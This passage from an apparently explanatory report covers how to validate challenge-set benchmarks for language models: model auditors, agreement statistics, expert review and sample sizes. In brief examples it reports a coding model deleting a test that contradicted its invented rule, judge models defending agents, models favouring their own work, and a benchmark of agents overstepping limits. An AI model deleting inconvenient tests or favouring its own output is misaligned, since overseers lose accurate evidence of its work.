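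The assumption behind the method fits an ordinary benchmark better than a challenge set. A statistical check might well flag the MedMistake question that GPT-5 failed and the much weaker Mistral Large answered correctly, but GPT-5 may have a weakness that Mistral Large lacks. A challenge set is meant to find such weaknesses, so a builder should use these flags to decide which items to read first rather than delete flagged items automatically.

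### Auditing benchmarks that experts had approved

The checks described so far apply to new candidates, but they can also find errors in benchmarks that experts have already reviewed. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, a tool that gives a language model a task's instructions, reference solution, checking program and environment description. The model looks for contradictions between them, cites the lines involved, and rates the severity of each problem and its own confidence.

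One audit examined ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that its creators and nine subject experts had reviewed in several rounds. After the audit, the creators confirmed 12 defects, each in a different task. One set of instructions named the wrong data file. Another asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecules, but the checking program searched for names such as "Foscarnet", so a model that followed the instructions exactly would have failed.

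Seven of the 12 defects were in the instructions, four in the reference solutions and one in a checking program. Tu and colleagues attribute such errors partly to the curse of knowledge. People who have already solved a task tend to treat their own choices as obvious and leave them out of the instructions. A reviewer who knows the field may supply the missing details without noticing that they are missing.

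Because the audit itself produced the list of 12 defects, the list cannot show how many the tool missed. For that, Tu and colleagues turned to 50 bioinformatics tasks from BIXBench, where other experts had independently revised 17. They divided the revisions into 24 separate issues and compared them with the tool's findings, using a judge model and then checking every exact match by hand:

| Auditors | Issues matched exactly | Findings to read |
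|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 11 of 24 | 114 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 24 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 24 | 66 |
| All five models together | 20 of 24 | 383 |

Each model found issues that the others missed, which is a good reason to use several. Requiring at least three models to match an issue reduced the number found to 11, so a majority vote would have lost much of the benefit. The full audit cost less than $15 in model fees, but a person still needs to read the findings. Tu and colleagues took under an hour to review the 272 findings that matched no expert revision. They kept 24 as strong candidates, which covered five distinct problems.

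The four issues that the models did not match exactly were mostly matters of convention in the field. For instance, none of the models flagged "frequency ratio" as ambiguous in one task. But all five flagged a reference solution that dropped two samples without the instructions mentioning it, a problem the experts had left alone. The omission may have had a good scientific reason, but a model that analyzed all the samples would have got a different answer.

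BenchGuard can also read an agent's attempt at the task. On ScienceAgentBench, this raised the number of confirmed defects that GPT-5.4 matched from 7 to 10. On BIXBench, where only summaries of the attempts were available, some models improved and others got worse. A pipeline that collects failures already has a complete attempt for each item, so trying this takes little extra work. The attempt is most useful when it contains a reasonable solution that the checking program rejected.

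### Apparent failures with a wrong answer key

A builder can start from the failures and look for the cause of each one, instead of auditing every item. NVIDIA released a tool for this, AutoFA, in November 2026. Park (2026) describes its two parts in *AutoFA*, a Korean account of the release. A judge model assigns each failure a cause from a known list, and a coding agent reads the records of failed runs to find new causes. The agent writes each new cause as a small program, so the same test can run on the next version of the model.

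Barlark's *AutoFA Asks Why Models Fail. Several Answers Involve Studying for the Test* (2026), an AI-written summary of NVIDIA's announcement, reports that wrong reference answers accounted for 11% of the failures on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. It also attributes 8% of failures across four visual benchmarks to faults in the task or the grader. If the first figure is right, a challenge set made from those CharXiv failures would start with wrong reference answers for about one item in nine, before any rewriting introduced new errors.

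False failures can be concentrated in a few items. In a published analysis of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the judge model concluded that the grader had rejected a correct answer in 62 failures, by Park's count. All 62 came from ten problems. A builder who groups suspect failures by item could remove many of them by repairing a few graders.

These diagnoses come from a model, which can wrongly fault either the task or the agent being tested. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, an agent that could run code came close to human annotators in deciding which was at fault, but weaker models attributed too many failures to the task. A pipeline that relied on such a model would discard genuine failures by the tested agent.

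### When a defect and a failure look the same

One of AutoFA's examples shows how hard it can be to tell a flawed question from a useful one. A model had to name the line in a chart that always stays above the others. It correctly noted that no line does, since blue overtakes yellow, but then reasoned that benchmark questions usually expect a line and answered "yellow" in all three attempts. Someone checking the question could easily reject it because it assumes a line that does not exist, but that would remove a useful test of whether a model can answer "none". The same tendency to follow test conventions explained 21% of the model's CharXiv failures.

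The other example is a programming task from the DeepSWE benchmark. GLM-5.3 had to let users of a scripting language replace one character in a string. In that language, position −1 already meant the last character when reading a string, but the instructions did not specify what should happen when writing to it. GLM-5.3 treated this as an error, as it was for arrays. It later wrote a test that expected the last character to change, then deleted the test as incorrect. A hidden test checked this case, and GLM-5.3 failed it.

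NVIDIA treats this as a failure of the agent, which invented a rule and kept it despite evidence against it. ProbeAgent's reviewer might have rejected the same task for enforcing an unstated requirement. Both positions are reasonable, because how the language reads strings suggests one answer and how it writes to arrays suggests another. More runs would show how often agents make each choice, but not whether a competent programmer should have known which to make.

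The same problem arises in most of MedMistake's items, where the mistake is recorded as an omission. A reviewing agent can flag that a reply proposing no drug may not need the ibuprofen warning. A physician still has to decide whether omitting the warning would be a mistake with the anxious patient, and one serious enough to count as a failure.

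## How well language models replace human validators

Physicians' time is expensive, so a builder may want a model validator to make the final decision on each item. The usual evidence that the model can do this is its rate of agreement with people. That rate can be high even if the model finds no defective items.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 items are defective, and that people have identified all 50. The table compares three imaginary validators:

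| Validator | Agreement with people | Defective items found | Sound items rejected | Defect rate among accepted items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 95% | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 5.0% |
| Rarely objects | 95% | 10 of 50 | 10 of 950 | 4.1% |
| Often objects | 93% | 40 of 50 | 60 of 950 | 1.1% |

The third validator has the lowest agreement but leaves by far the fewest defects. When defective items are this rare, agreement mostly reflects how a validator judges the sound ones, as it did in BenchBench's human audit. Agreement also depends on the defect rate. Among items selected because models failed them, a third may be defective, and the validator that accepts everything would then agree with people only two-thirds of the time.

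Cohen's kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance agreement:

κ = (P(observed) − P(chance)) / (1 − P(chance))

For the validator that accepts everything, both probabilities are 0.95, so kappa is 0. For the one that often objects, they are 0.93 and 0.86, so kappa is 0.5. But kappa is unstable when one label is very rare, because a few disagreements on the rare cases can bring it close to zero. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, one judge model's kappa with human annotators was 0.85 for violations involving file reading and about zero for two kinds of violation that hardly ever occurred. A builder therefore also needs the detection rate, which is the share of defective items that the validator finds, and the number of defective items it is based on.

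### High agreement and low detection on sentence pairs

The most careful comparison of the two measures comes from research on grammar. A *minimal pair* is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, one meant to be acceptable and the other not. A language model passes if it gives the sentence meant to be acceptable the higher probability. Native speakers don't always prefer that sentence. For example, "James is pleasant to flee from" is meant to be acceptable and "James is apt to flee from" is not, but only half of the people asked preferred the first.

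Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested whether models can find minimal pairs whose label people reject. About 20 crowd workers had judged each of 348 English pairs, and 12 native speakers had judged each of 1,693 pairs in Quebec French. A label counted as rejected if at most half of the judges chose the intended sentence, which happened in 19 of the English pairs and 112 of the French ones.

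Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna each validated every pair in two ways. In the forced-choice version, the model chose which sentence was more natural, and a wrong choice flagged the pair. In the rating version, the model scored each sentence separately from 1 to 5, and the pair was flagged unless the intended sentence scored higher. An additional validator used the majority vote of the three models' forced choices.

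To compare the models with people, Tang and Qu shuffled each pair's judges 1,000 times. The first one, three or five judges served as a human panel, and the remaining judges set the standard for both the panel and the models. The English results were:

| Validator | Agreement with held-out majority | Rejected labels found | Flags that were correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 86.9% | 47% | 16% | 0.24 |
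| Three judges | 91.9% | 46% | 26% | 0.33 |
| Five judges | 93.4% | 44% | 32% | 0.37 |
| Models, forced choice | 93.7–95.3% | 9–20% | 21–36% | 0.15–0.22 |
| Models, ratings | 81.2–90.1% | 38–52% | 9–19% | 0.15–0.25 |
| Majority of three forced choices | 94.9% | 11% | 29% | 0.16 |

F1 combines the two middle columns into one score, which is high only if both are high. The forced-choice models agreed with the held-out majority more often than a panel of five people did, but they found fewer than half as many rejected labels as a single judge did. They nearly always chose the benchmark's label, which is usually right. The ratings caught more of the bad labels but also flagged many good ones.

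Adding human judges to a panel made its flags twice as likely to be correct. It hardly changed how many rejected labels the panel found, probably because people were almost evenly split on many of these pairs.

English had only 19 rejected labels, so the models' 9–20% is about two to four pairs, while a single judge found nine. Before collecting any model output, Tang and Qu had preregistered a stricter test, which required the best validator to have a clearly lower F1 than three judges. It scored 0.077 lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.304 lower to 0.150 higher, so they call the result a "weak pass". In French, the forced-choice models did much better, finding 38–46% of the rejected labels, compared with 50% for one judge. Across both languages, no validator had a higher F1 than a panel of three judges.

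Tang and Qu later tried showing a model the label and asking whether native speakers would agree with it. In English, this raised detection to 28–40% but also increased false alarms, and the F1 was at best about that of one judge.

### What model validation does to the scores

Wrongly flagged pairs would do less harm if they were a random selection. To test whether they were, Tang and Qu ran ten open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on both benchmarks. They filtered mainly with Gemini's ratings, which had the best F1 in English, and then looked only at pairs whose label most people supported.

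Among these sound pairs, those the filter flagged were 18.9 percentage points harder for the tested models than those it accepted, and they were harder in all 70 combinations of tested model and validator. In one French pair, 92% of the judges chose "matériaux" over "médiums" as the word for a painter's materials. All seven validators flagged the pair, and eight of the ten tested models preferred "médiums".

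Removing everything the filter flagged raised the models' scores by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of random pairs left them unchanged. At most 2 of the 45 pairs of models changed places in the rankings, so the filter could be acceptable for a benchmark meant only to rank models. It is a serious problem for a challenge set, because it removes items that people accept and models fail.

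People also tend to disagree about hard pairs, so part of the effect is not specific to language models. In a follow-up analysis, sound pairs flagged by one human judge were 13.7 points harder than the rest, and those flagged by a panel of three were 21.7 points harder. Those flagged by Gemini's ratings fell in between, at 19.5 points harder. The forced-choice results are stronger evidence of a bias specific to models, because the forced-choice validators flagged about as many sound pairs as the panel of three did, but the pairs they flagged were 27.5 to 30.4 points harder.

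Human filtering also raises scores, because it removes wrong labels that had unfairly lowered them, so it is fairer to compare the two filters with each other. On the French benchmark, the models scored 3.4 points higher after Gemini's filtering than after human filtering. Gemini removed 426 pairs, including 341 sound ones, more than a fifth of the sound pairs. On the English benchmark, where Gemini removed only 31 pairs, the average score was the same after either filter.

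Tang and Qu then froze the whole procedure and repeated it on 756 Dutch pairs. The sound pairs that Gemini flagged were 13.4 points harder, and removing all the flagged pairs raised scores by 1.6 points more than random removal. The average score was again about the same as after human filtering. The bias toward flagging harder pairs therefore appears in all three languages, but only the French scores were higher than human validation would have given.

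The study covers only grammar, where the standard is what native speakers prefer, so a rejected label may reflect dialect as much as error. None of the tested models was large. The validators had to answer immediately, without explanation, so a model that reasons at length might do better. Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged pairs to human judges instead of deleting them, which takes little work if few pairs are flagged and keeps hard items from being deleted by mistake.

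### Three more favorable results

*MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result for a model validator. The benchmark has 1,613 questions about simulated workplace records, such as what a deadline was at 14:00 on a day when it changed several times. The validator checked whether the cited records supported the reference answer, and looked for ambiguous questions and leaked answers. Three annotators then reviewed 50 items the validator had accepted and 50 it had rejected, without knowing which were which.

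No annotator rejected any of the 50 items the validator accepted. Of the 50 it rejected, at least one annotator rejected 29, and all three passed the other 21. The annotators and the validator therefore agreed on only 79 of the 100 items. This is well below the agreement in the grammar study, although this validator looks far more useful. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the validator had rejected half the items in this sample.

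Finding no defects in 50 accepted items is good evidence that few remain, but it is compatible with a true defect rate of up to about 6%. The 21 rejected items that people would have kept are a greater concern for a challenge set. Lee and colleagues take them as a sign that the validator is conservative, which is a reasonable policy if replacements are easy to produce. They don't report whether those items were harder for models than the accepted ones, as the grammar study suggests they might be.

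*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026), a benchmark of whether models know the limits of their own abilities, reports a second favorable figure, an error rate of 0.24%. One author audited 420 items with the automatic scores hidden and disagreed with the automatic label on 42. In a separate pass, the author attributed 40 of these disagreements to errors in extracting a model's answer from its reply, one to an ambiguous case and one to a genuine labeling error. Only the labeling error counts toward the 0.24%.

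Extraction errors matter to anyone using the scores, because they can turn a correct reply into a failure. Counting all 42 disagreements gives an error rate of 10%, though 35 of them came from one experiment. The audit is also weak evidence that the reference answers are right. According to the documentation released with the benchmark, the check of answers for its 597 agent tasks was unfinished, and some answers may be wrong.

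MIRROR's main question bank shows a risk of using models as validators. Language models wrote the questions, and a question stayed only if at least two of three other models identified the same correct answer. This rule removes many wrong answers, but it also removes sound questions that most models get wrong. Using it to build a challenge set would discard many of the questions that the failure search had found.

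The third result concerns a different decision: whether the agent or the task is at fault when an attempt fails. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes AutoTriage, a system that gives a judge model the record of the attempt and, in its strongest version, a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) where it can run the code and tests. With GPT-5.2 Codex as the judge, kappa with human annotators was 0.833, compared with 0.929 between two humans. According to an account of the study covering two benchmarks, the human standard is based on 158 human annotations.

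A kappa of 0.833 is high, and a judge that attributed every failure to the agent could not reach it. But it doesn't show whether the remaining errors would discard good items or keep defective ones. The weaker judges attributed too many failures to the task, producing plausible defenses of the agent instead of identifying the cause.

### Why the results differ

The three validators had different evidence to work with. In MMEnterprise-Bench, the model could compare the answer with the records, and AutoTriage could run the code. A grammar validator can rely only on its own judgment of what sounds natural, so any bias in that judgment directly affects the verdict. MedMistake's items fall in between, since a model can look up a drug interaction but not whether a good reply has to mention it.

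Models find some defects more easily than others, even when they have a formal text to check. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) had models audit mathematics problems written in Lean, a language in which software can check proofs. The models compared each formal statement with the original problem, looking for one kind of error at a time. They found most of the errors but raised many false alarms, whereas the forced-choice validators in the grammar study did the opposite. The models were good at spotting explicit discrepancies, such as mismatched definitions, but worse at judging whether the formal version kept the mathematical meaning.

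Running the code can also help, but not reliably. Records of agents' attempts helped Tu and colleagues find more of the confirmed defects in ScienceAgentBench. But in *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?*, being able to run the task made GPT-5.4 more likely to attribute errors to its own code instead of the benchmark. Gemini was mostly unaffected. AutoTriage's weaker judges had the opposite bias, so a builder can't correct for either bias without checking which one a particular model has.

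The starting sample also affects what a study can measure. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* used defects that the makers of coding benchmarks had acknowledged when they released corrected versions. An agent based on GPT-5.4 received only the original tasks and identified 35–60% of the defects with the right cause. Counting every defective task it flagged, whatever reason it gave, would have overstated detection by up to 54 percentage points. This test is harder than reviewing a sample of accepted items, and it measures detection directly, whereas an audit like MIRROR's may contain too few defects to measure it at all.

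Finally, Lee and colleagues used three auditors who did not know the model's decision, while the MIRROR audit relied on one author, who also decided which disagreements were genuine errors. In a separate MIRROR exercise, five people labeled 600 items, and all five agreed on 85.5% of them. This shows that the labels are fairly repeatable, but it doesn't test the author's decisions about the 42 disagreements.

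### Shared errors and preference for a model's own work

If the validator and the target model make the same mistakes, the validator will remove sound items that the target fails. For example, a validator that also classifies sertraline and ibuprofen as safe together will mark the ibuprofen item's reference answer as wrong. A validator may also keep a defective item because it makes the same error as the reference answer.

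The share of sound items that a challenge set loses depends on how often the validator wrongly rejects items the target model fails, which can differ from its overall false alarm rate. Suppose that the target model fails 100 of 1,000 sound items, and that the validator wrongly rejects 100 of the same 1,000, a false alarm rate of 10%. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, about 10 items will be in both groups, and the challenge set will lose a tenth of its sound items. If 50 are in both groups, it will lose half.

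Tang and Qu suggest that the overlap in their study arises because language models learn from similar text and so find the same sentences unnatural. Their data can't establish the cause but do show that choosing a validator from another company is not enough to avoid the overlap. The ten tested models did not come from Anthropic or OpenAI, yet the sound pairs that Claude and GPT-6 Luna flagged were much harder for them.

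Combining several validators helps only if their errors differ, and the result also depends on the voting rule. In the English grammar test, a majority vote of three models flagged 1.7% of the pairs, although people had rejected 5.5% of the labels. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also warns that pooling automated readers does not by itself make their diagnosis of failures reliable. It recommends rerunning the same work with one controlled change in the agent, its software or the environment to see whether the failure persists, a result that does not depend on the validators' judgments.

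A second problem is that models can favor their own work when they review it. The research group Epoch AI has been testing whether models can do its staff's regular tasks, which include graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that the group holds the models' work to the standard it expects of people. In the November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

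Validating test items is a different task, so the size of the effect there is unknown. But it could occur in pipelines such as ProbeAgent, where one model both builds and reviews the tasks. If a person corrects an item and the model then chooses between the two versions, it may favor its own.

### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical procedure for deciding whether a model can replace human annotators. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 items. The test then leaves out one person at a time and checks whether that person or the model better matches the remaining annotators.

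For each person left out, ρ(model) is the share of items on which the model matches the others at least as well as that person does. ρ(person) is the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count toward both. The model beats that person if a significance test supports

ρ(model) > ρ(person) − ε

where ε is an allowance for the fact that people cost more. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. After a correction for running several tests, the model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

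The allowance is largest where the people are most qualified, so a model can pass while being somewhat worse than the experts it replaces. It can even pass without finding any defects. Suppose three physicians review 100 items and all flag the same five. A model that accepts everything ties with each physician on 95 items and loses on five, so ρ(model) is 0.95 and ρ(person) is 1. With an allowance of 0.2, ρ(model) only has to be reliably above 0.8, so the model passes easily.

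Calderon and colleagues describe the same flaw in a set of ratings where 89% of the scores were 5, so a model that always answered 5 would pass. They correct for this by weighting the items so that each label counts equally. In the physicians' example, the five defective items together then carry as much weight as the 95 sound ones, ρ(model) falls to 0.5, and the model fails. But by their formula, the 100 weighted items provide only as much information as 19 equally weighted ones, because half of the result depends on five items.

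On nine of the ten datasets in the study, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The results depended heavily on the exact question, so a builder should test each decision separately. For images of skin lesions, for example, all the models tested passed when judging color but had trouble with asymmetry and irregular borders.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer version in November that doesn't require the same people to label every item. It repeatedly draws a panel of at least three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label, and uses Krippendorff's alpha to measure how much the panel's agreement changes. By default, the model fails if it increases disagreement by more than 10%. For example, if three physicians agree perfectly and flag 5% of the items, replacing one of their labels per item with the label of a model that accepts everything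 lowers alpha from 1 to about 0.48, so the model fails.

Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough for the test. Omar and colleagues advise using it only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that people's judgments have too little in common for a model to match. The ambiguity ratings in BenchBench's audit would not meet this threshold.

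Both tests treat the annotators' shared opinion as the standard. In the original version, a model gets the best possible score by predicting the majority vote every time. A validator therefore loses points for flagging a defect the experts missed, although finding such defects is one of the best reasons to use a model. Neither test measures whether the validator's errors coincide with those of the models the benchmark will evaluate. To check this, a builder has to run the target models on the sound items the validator rejected and compare their scores with those on the items it accepted, as Tang and Qu did.

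Many benchmark builders have access to only one physician. For this case, Calderon and colleagues propose treating the expert's labels as correct and comparing the model with less qualified people, such as medical students. Passing this comparison would show that the model is a reasonable alternative to the students for the remaining items, but not that it can replace the physician.

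## What experts should decide, and how many items they must check

Several of MedMistake's questions depend on whether a reply that proposes no drug must still warn about an interaction. A physician who reviews finished items has to make that medical judgment again for each of these questions. If the physician makes it before the pipeline runs, the builder can write it into the prompts, which prevents most of the unfair items.

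### Direction before any item exists

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, October 2026) measured how much this kind of direction helps an agent that builds benchmarks. Its system, AutoBenchmark, runs for ten rounds. In each round, the agent writes or revises ten tasks, two solver models attempt them, and a judge model decides whether the benchmark is valid, correct, feasible and useful. The next round starts from the hardest version the judge has accepted so far. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 serves as the agent, the judge and one of the solvers.

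In one run, the agent received only general rules and chose its own subject. In two others it built Rebuttal Bench, which tests whether a model can tell if an author's reply resolves a peer reviewer's objection. One of these runs began with a single sentence about the aim. The other began with a detailed specification and a selection of sources, such as published exchanges between reviewers and authors. Lower scores mean harder tasks:

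| Direction from a person | Muse Spark (in the loop) | Muse Glimmer (in the loop) | Nemotron (held out) | Claude Opus 5 (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, subject chosen by the agent | 90 | 84 | 80 | 98.0 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed specification and sources | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

The detailed specification roughly halved the scores of Muse Spark and Nemotron. The scores of both held-out models also fell, so the tasks are also hard for models that the agent was not working against. The effect was smaller on Graveyard Bench, where a model has to avoid proposing research ideas that have already failed. Opus 5's score there fell only from 90.7 to 84.4.

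Advice also helped in the middle of a run. In SilentTrain Bench, a model must repair training code that runs without errors but produces worse results. After five rounds Muse Spark still scored above 92, so the researchers split the run into two branches. In one branch, a person told the agent to set jobs lasting several hours, to use complete source files instead of excerpts, and to grade each repair by testing how the code behaves. Muse Spark's final score was 64.2 with this advice and 88.1 without it, and Nemotron's was 48.8 with it and 83.8 without it.

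Each score covers only ten tasks, so a change on one task can move it by ten points. The researchers made only one autonomous run, and it used a different subject, so the gap between 90 and 43.5 doesn't separate the effect of direction from the effect of the subject. The two Rebuttal Bench runs are a fairer comparison, although both the specification and the sources changed between them. Muse Spark also wrote, solved, graded and approved the tasks, so it may have missed its own errors.

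The judge did catch some defects that the scores could not show. One version of Rebuttal Bench scored 47.4, the lowest in its run at that point, so a builder who looked only at difficulty would have kept it. The judge found it infeasible, and the agent went back to an earlier version.

For a medical benchmark, an expert could decide in advance which omissions count as mistakes, how much a single reply can reasonably cover, which guidelines to follow on disputed points, and which specialties to include. The builder can then give these rules to a model validator as well. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes such an arrangement, in which a review agent applies criteria written by experts in task design, and the draft's author revises it until it is ready for two human reviewers. The team adds recurring faults to the criteria.

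### How KLEAR got from 1,964 candidates to 287 items

Someone still has to read the finished items, however good the direction. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe one of the better documented review procedures in *KLEAR*. They started with Korean exam questions, and for nearly all of these, at least two of three Korean models had given wrong answers. GPT-5.5 then wrote new questions that need the same knowledge but make it harder to apply. For example, a question might require knowing that deposit insurance has a limit per bank and working out from this that someone with large savings should use several banks.

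To keep the knowledge the same, GPT-5.5 first lists the facts and rules behind the original question. It then audits each new question against eleven criteria. Six concern the question itself:

- The reference answer is correct.
- No other option is correct.
- The wording allows only one reading.
- The question needs no subject knowledge outside the list.
- The text is free of formatting and spelling errors.
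- The question requires the intended kind of reasoning.

The other five check that a model needs the knowledge and the reasoning to answer the question. The question must require knowledge at the original level, contain no shortcut and not state the listed facts. Each wrong option must result from one identifiable error, and no option may simply match a fact in the text. A much weaker model, GPT-5-nano, must also answer the question wrongly. A candidate that fails any of these requirements gets one revision.

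| Stage | Candidates | Passed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated checks, first version | 1,964 | 294 | 15.0% |
| Automated checks, after revision by GPT-5.5 | 1,662 | 329 | 19.8% |
| Human review | 301 | 252 | 83.7% |
| Human review, after revision from reviewers' comments | 49 | 35 | 71.4% |

The automated checks passed 623 candidates in all. People reviewed 301 of them, partly because time and money ran out, and the benchmark contains only the 287 that they accepted. The reviewers worked in two stages. They first saw the question, the options and the reference answer, and recorded three judgments. Only then did they see the list of facts and rules and make the other two:

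| Criterion | Stage | Share of the 301 that failed |
|---|---|---|
| The Korean is natural and clear | 1 | 7.0% |
| The case describes a realistic situation | 1 | 3.3% |
| Length, grammar and format do not give the answer away | 1 | 5.0% |
| The listed knowledge and the case support the answer | 2 | 2.0% |
| The question requires the intended kind of reasoning | 2 | 4.3% |

All 301 candidates had passed every automated criterion, but human reviewers still found a defect in 49. The reviewers had to give a reason for each objection, and GPT-5.5 used these reasons to revise the questions. The revised questions went through the same human review, which rejected 14. Eight of the 14 failed a criterion they had met before the revision.

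A builder should treat a corrected item as a new one. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) discusses a test in which three models repaired flawed questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. An automated checker then found new flaws in 56–68% of the repaired questions. No expert confirmed those flaws, so the true rate could be lower.

KLEAR is a better guide to organizing a review than to establishing that answers are right. Its reviewers were professional annotators, although 47% of the final questions require specialized knowledge in fields such as law or medicine. They checked each answer against a list that GPT-5.5 wrote, so a mistake in the list could have led them to accept a wrong answer. GPT-6.1 Sol later chose the reference answer on 92% of the questions, which suggests that few answers are badly wrong. But the two models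 come from the same company and may share errors.

### What reviewers should see first

Reviewers may not notice unclear wording once they have seen the explanation behind a question, so KLEAR's reviewers judged the wording first. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) withheld more information from reviewers in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*. They wanted to know how many reference answers were wrong in Spider-Realistic, a set of 508 questions that a model answers by writing an SQL database query.

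Two database engineers saw each question, the structure of the database and the reference query, but not any model's answer or whether an automated audit had flagged the question. They also had to run the query, which matters because some defects are hard to spot by reading alone. For example, 9 of the 51 queries they found defective searched for a text value with the wrong capitalization.

For the ibuprofen item, a similar review could have four steps:

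1. The physician reads only the patient's message and writes down what a good reply must contain.
2. The physician sees the reference answer and decides whether it is medically correct and whether a good reply really has to meet it.
3. The physician reads a few model replies with the judge model's verdicts and decides whether the verdicts are fair.
4. If the item needs correcting, the physician looks at the original conversation.

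The first step is the most useful for MedMistake's items, because when a physician's own answer omits the warning, we learn that a good reply can fail the item. Proniakin and colleagues could not have learned this from the two questions they asked their experts.

Writing an answer takes longer than approving one, so a builder could ask the physician to write answers only for the first few items of each type. If those match the reference answers, the physician could simply review the reference answers for the rest. Someone without medical training can check for clumsy wording and leaked answers beforehand.

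Reviewers still need the full set of evidence to judge questions of fact. For *FinTradeBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial reasoning, the reviewer examined the question, the reference answer, the grading criteria and the financial data available on the relevant date, and checked, among other things, that the company and date matched the evidence. The reviewer accepted 400 of 403 items. An earlier screen had removed unsupported items, which may explain the high rate, but a lenient reviewer would produce the same result.

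### Why two people should review each item

The reported defect rate can depend on which expert checks the questions. Liu and colleagues had two engineers judge whether the reference query was defective in each of 153 questions. The engineers agreed on 94.1% of them, with a high kappa of 0.863. Yet on the 73 questions that the audit had flagged, one engineer found 56.2% defective and the other 45.2%, so a builder with a single expert would have reported one of these figures without knowing about the other.

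A second reviewer also catches defects that the first one misses. Suppose that 28% of the items are defective and a reviewer catches 80% of the defects. If the reviewer rejects no sound items, about 7% of the accepted items are still defective. If two such reviewers miss defects independently and either can reject an item, the rate falls to about 1.5%. Real reviewers tend to miss the same difficult defects, so the improvement would be smaller.

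The overlap between the two reviewers' findings gives a rough estimate of how many defects both missed. Ecologists use the same method, capture–recapture, to count animals. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 defects, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same. The second reviewer has found half of the first one's defects, which suggests that the second reviewer's 15 are about half of all the defects. The estimated total is therefore 30 (20 × 15 / 10). Together they have found 25, so about five remain. The estimate is too low if some defects are hard for everyone to see.

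This works only if the reviewers do not see each other's verdicts until both have finished. In KLEAR's first batch, two people reviewed each candidate and either could reject it. *Continual Learning Exam* also requires both reviewers to accept a task. Requiring both to accept can remove too many items from a challenge set, because people tend to disagree about hard items, as the grammar study in the previous section found. Some of these items can be kept after a discussion or a third expert's review. In Liu and colleagues' study, the project lead settled the 13 disagreements and could choose a verdict that neither engineer had given.

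### How many items make a useful sample

Expert time may not stretch to every item. If experts review a random sample of *n* items and accept a share *p*, the 95% interval for the validity rate of the whole set is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

MedMistake's experts accepted 215 of 299 items, or 71.9%. The margin of error is 5.1 percentage points, which gives an interval of about 67% to 77%. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small samples and extreme rates, is almost the same, at 66.6% to 76.7%.

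If the 299 items are representative, experts would reject roughly 800 to 1,130 of the 3,390 items in MedMistake-All. No one has shown that they are, and the shortage of diagnostic questions among the accepted items is a reason to doubt it. The range also accounts only for random sampling error. If the researchers sent the most promising items to the experts first, the number of defective items could be well above 1,130.

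To plan a sample, a builder can turn the formula around. Estimating a rate *p* to within a margin *d* takes

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

items. For a defect rate of about 10% and a margin of 3 points, that is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 384. Other cases give:

| Expected defect rate | Items for a margin of 3 points | Items for a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 203 | 73 |
| 10% | 384 | 138 |
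| 20% | 683 | 246 |
| 30% | 896 | 323 |

The size of the whole set has little effect on how many items experts must check, unless the set is small. The 384 items are enough for a set of a million, and a set of 3,390 still needs about 345. A set of 211 needs 136, nearly two-thirds of the total, so the builder might as well review everything.

When a sample contains no defects, the formula wrongly gives a margin of zero. The *rule of three* instead puts the highest plausible defect rate at about 3/n, where *n* is the number of items checked. This is roughly the rate *p* at which the chance of finding no defects, (1 − p)ⁿ, is 5%.

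The limit of about 6% for MMEnterprise-Bench's 50 accepted items comes from this rule. One defect would have raised it to about 9%. To show that the defect rate is probably below 1%, reviewers would have to read about 300 items without finding a defect.

All of these calculations assume that the items are independent, but a pipeline can produce many items with the same flaw. Six of MedMistake's accepted items concern bleeding from an SSRI combined with an NSAID, and an unfair rule about warnings could make all six defective at once. For groups of *k* similar items, a sample is worth only as much as one that is smaller by a factor of

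1 + (k − 1)ρ

where ρ measures how closely the verdicts within a group go together, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If a sample of 300 consists of groups of six and ρ is 0.5, the factor is 3.5, and the sample is worth about 86 independent items. Drawing one item from each group avoids the problem.

The first sample can be small. If a physician rejects 14 of the first 50 items, the builder knows the defect rate is high, and the physician's reasons may show which prompt to change. Reviewing another 334 items before changing the prompt would mostly give a more precise estimate of a rate the builder will not accept.

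### Flagged items alone are not enough

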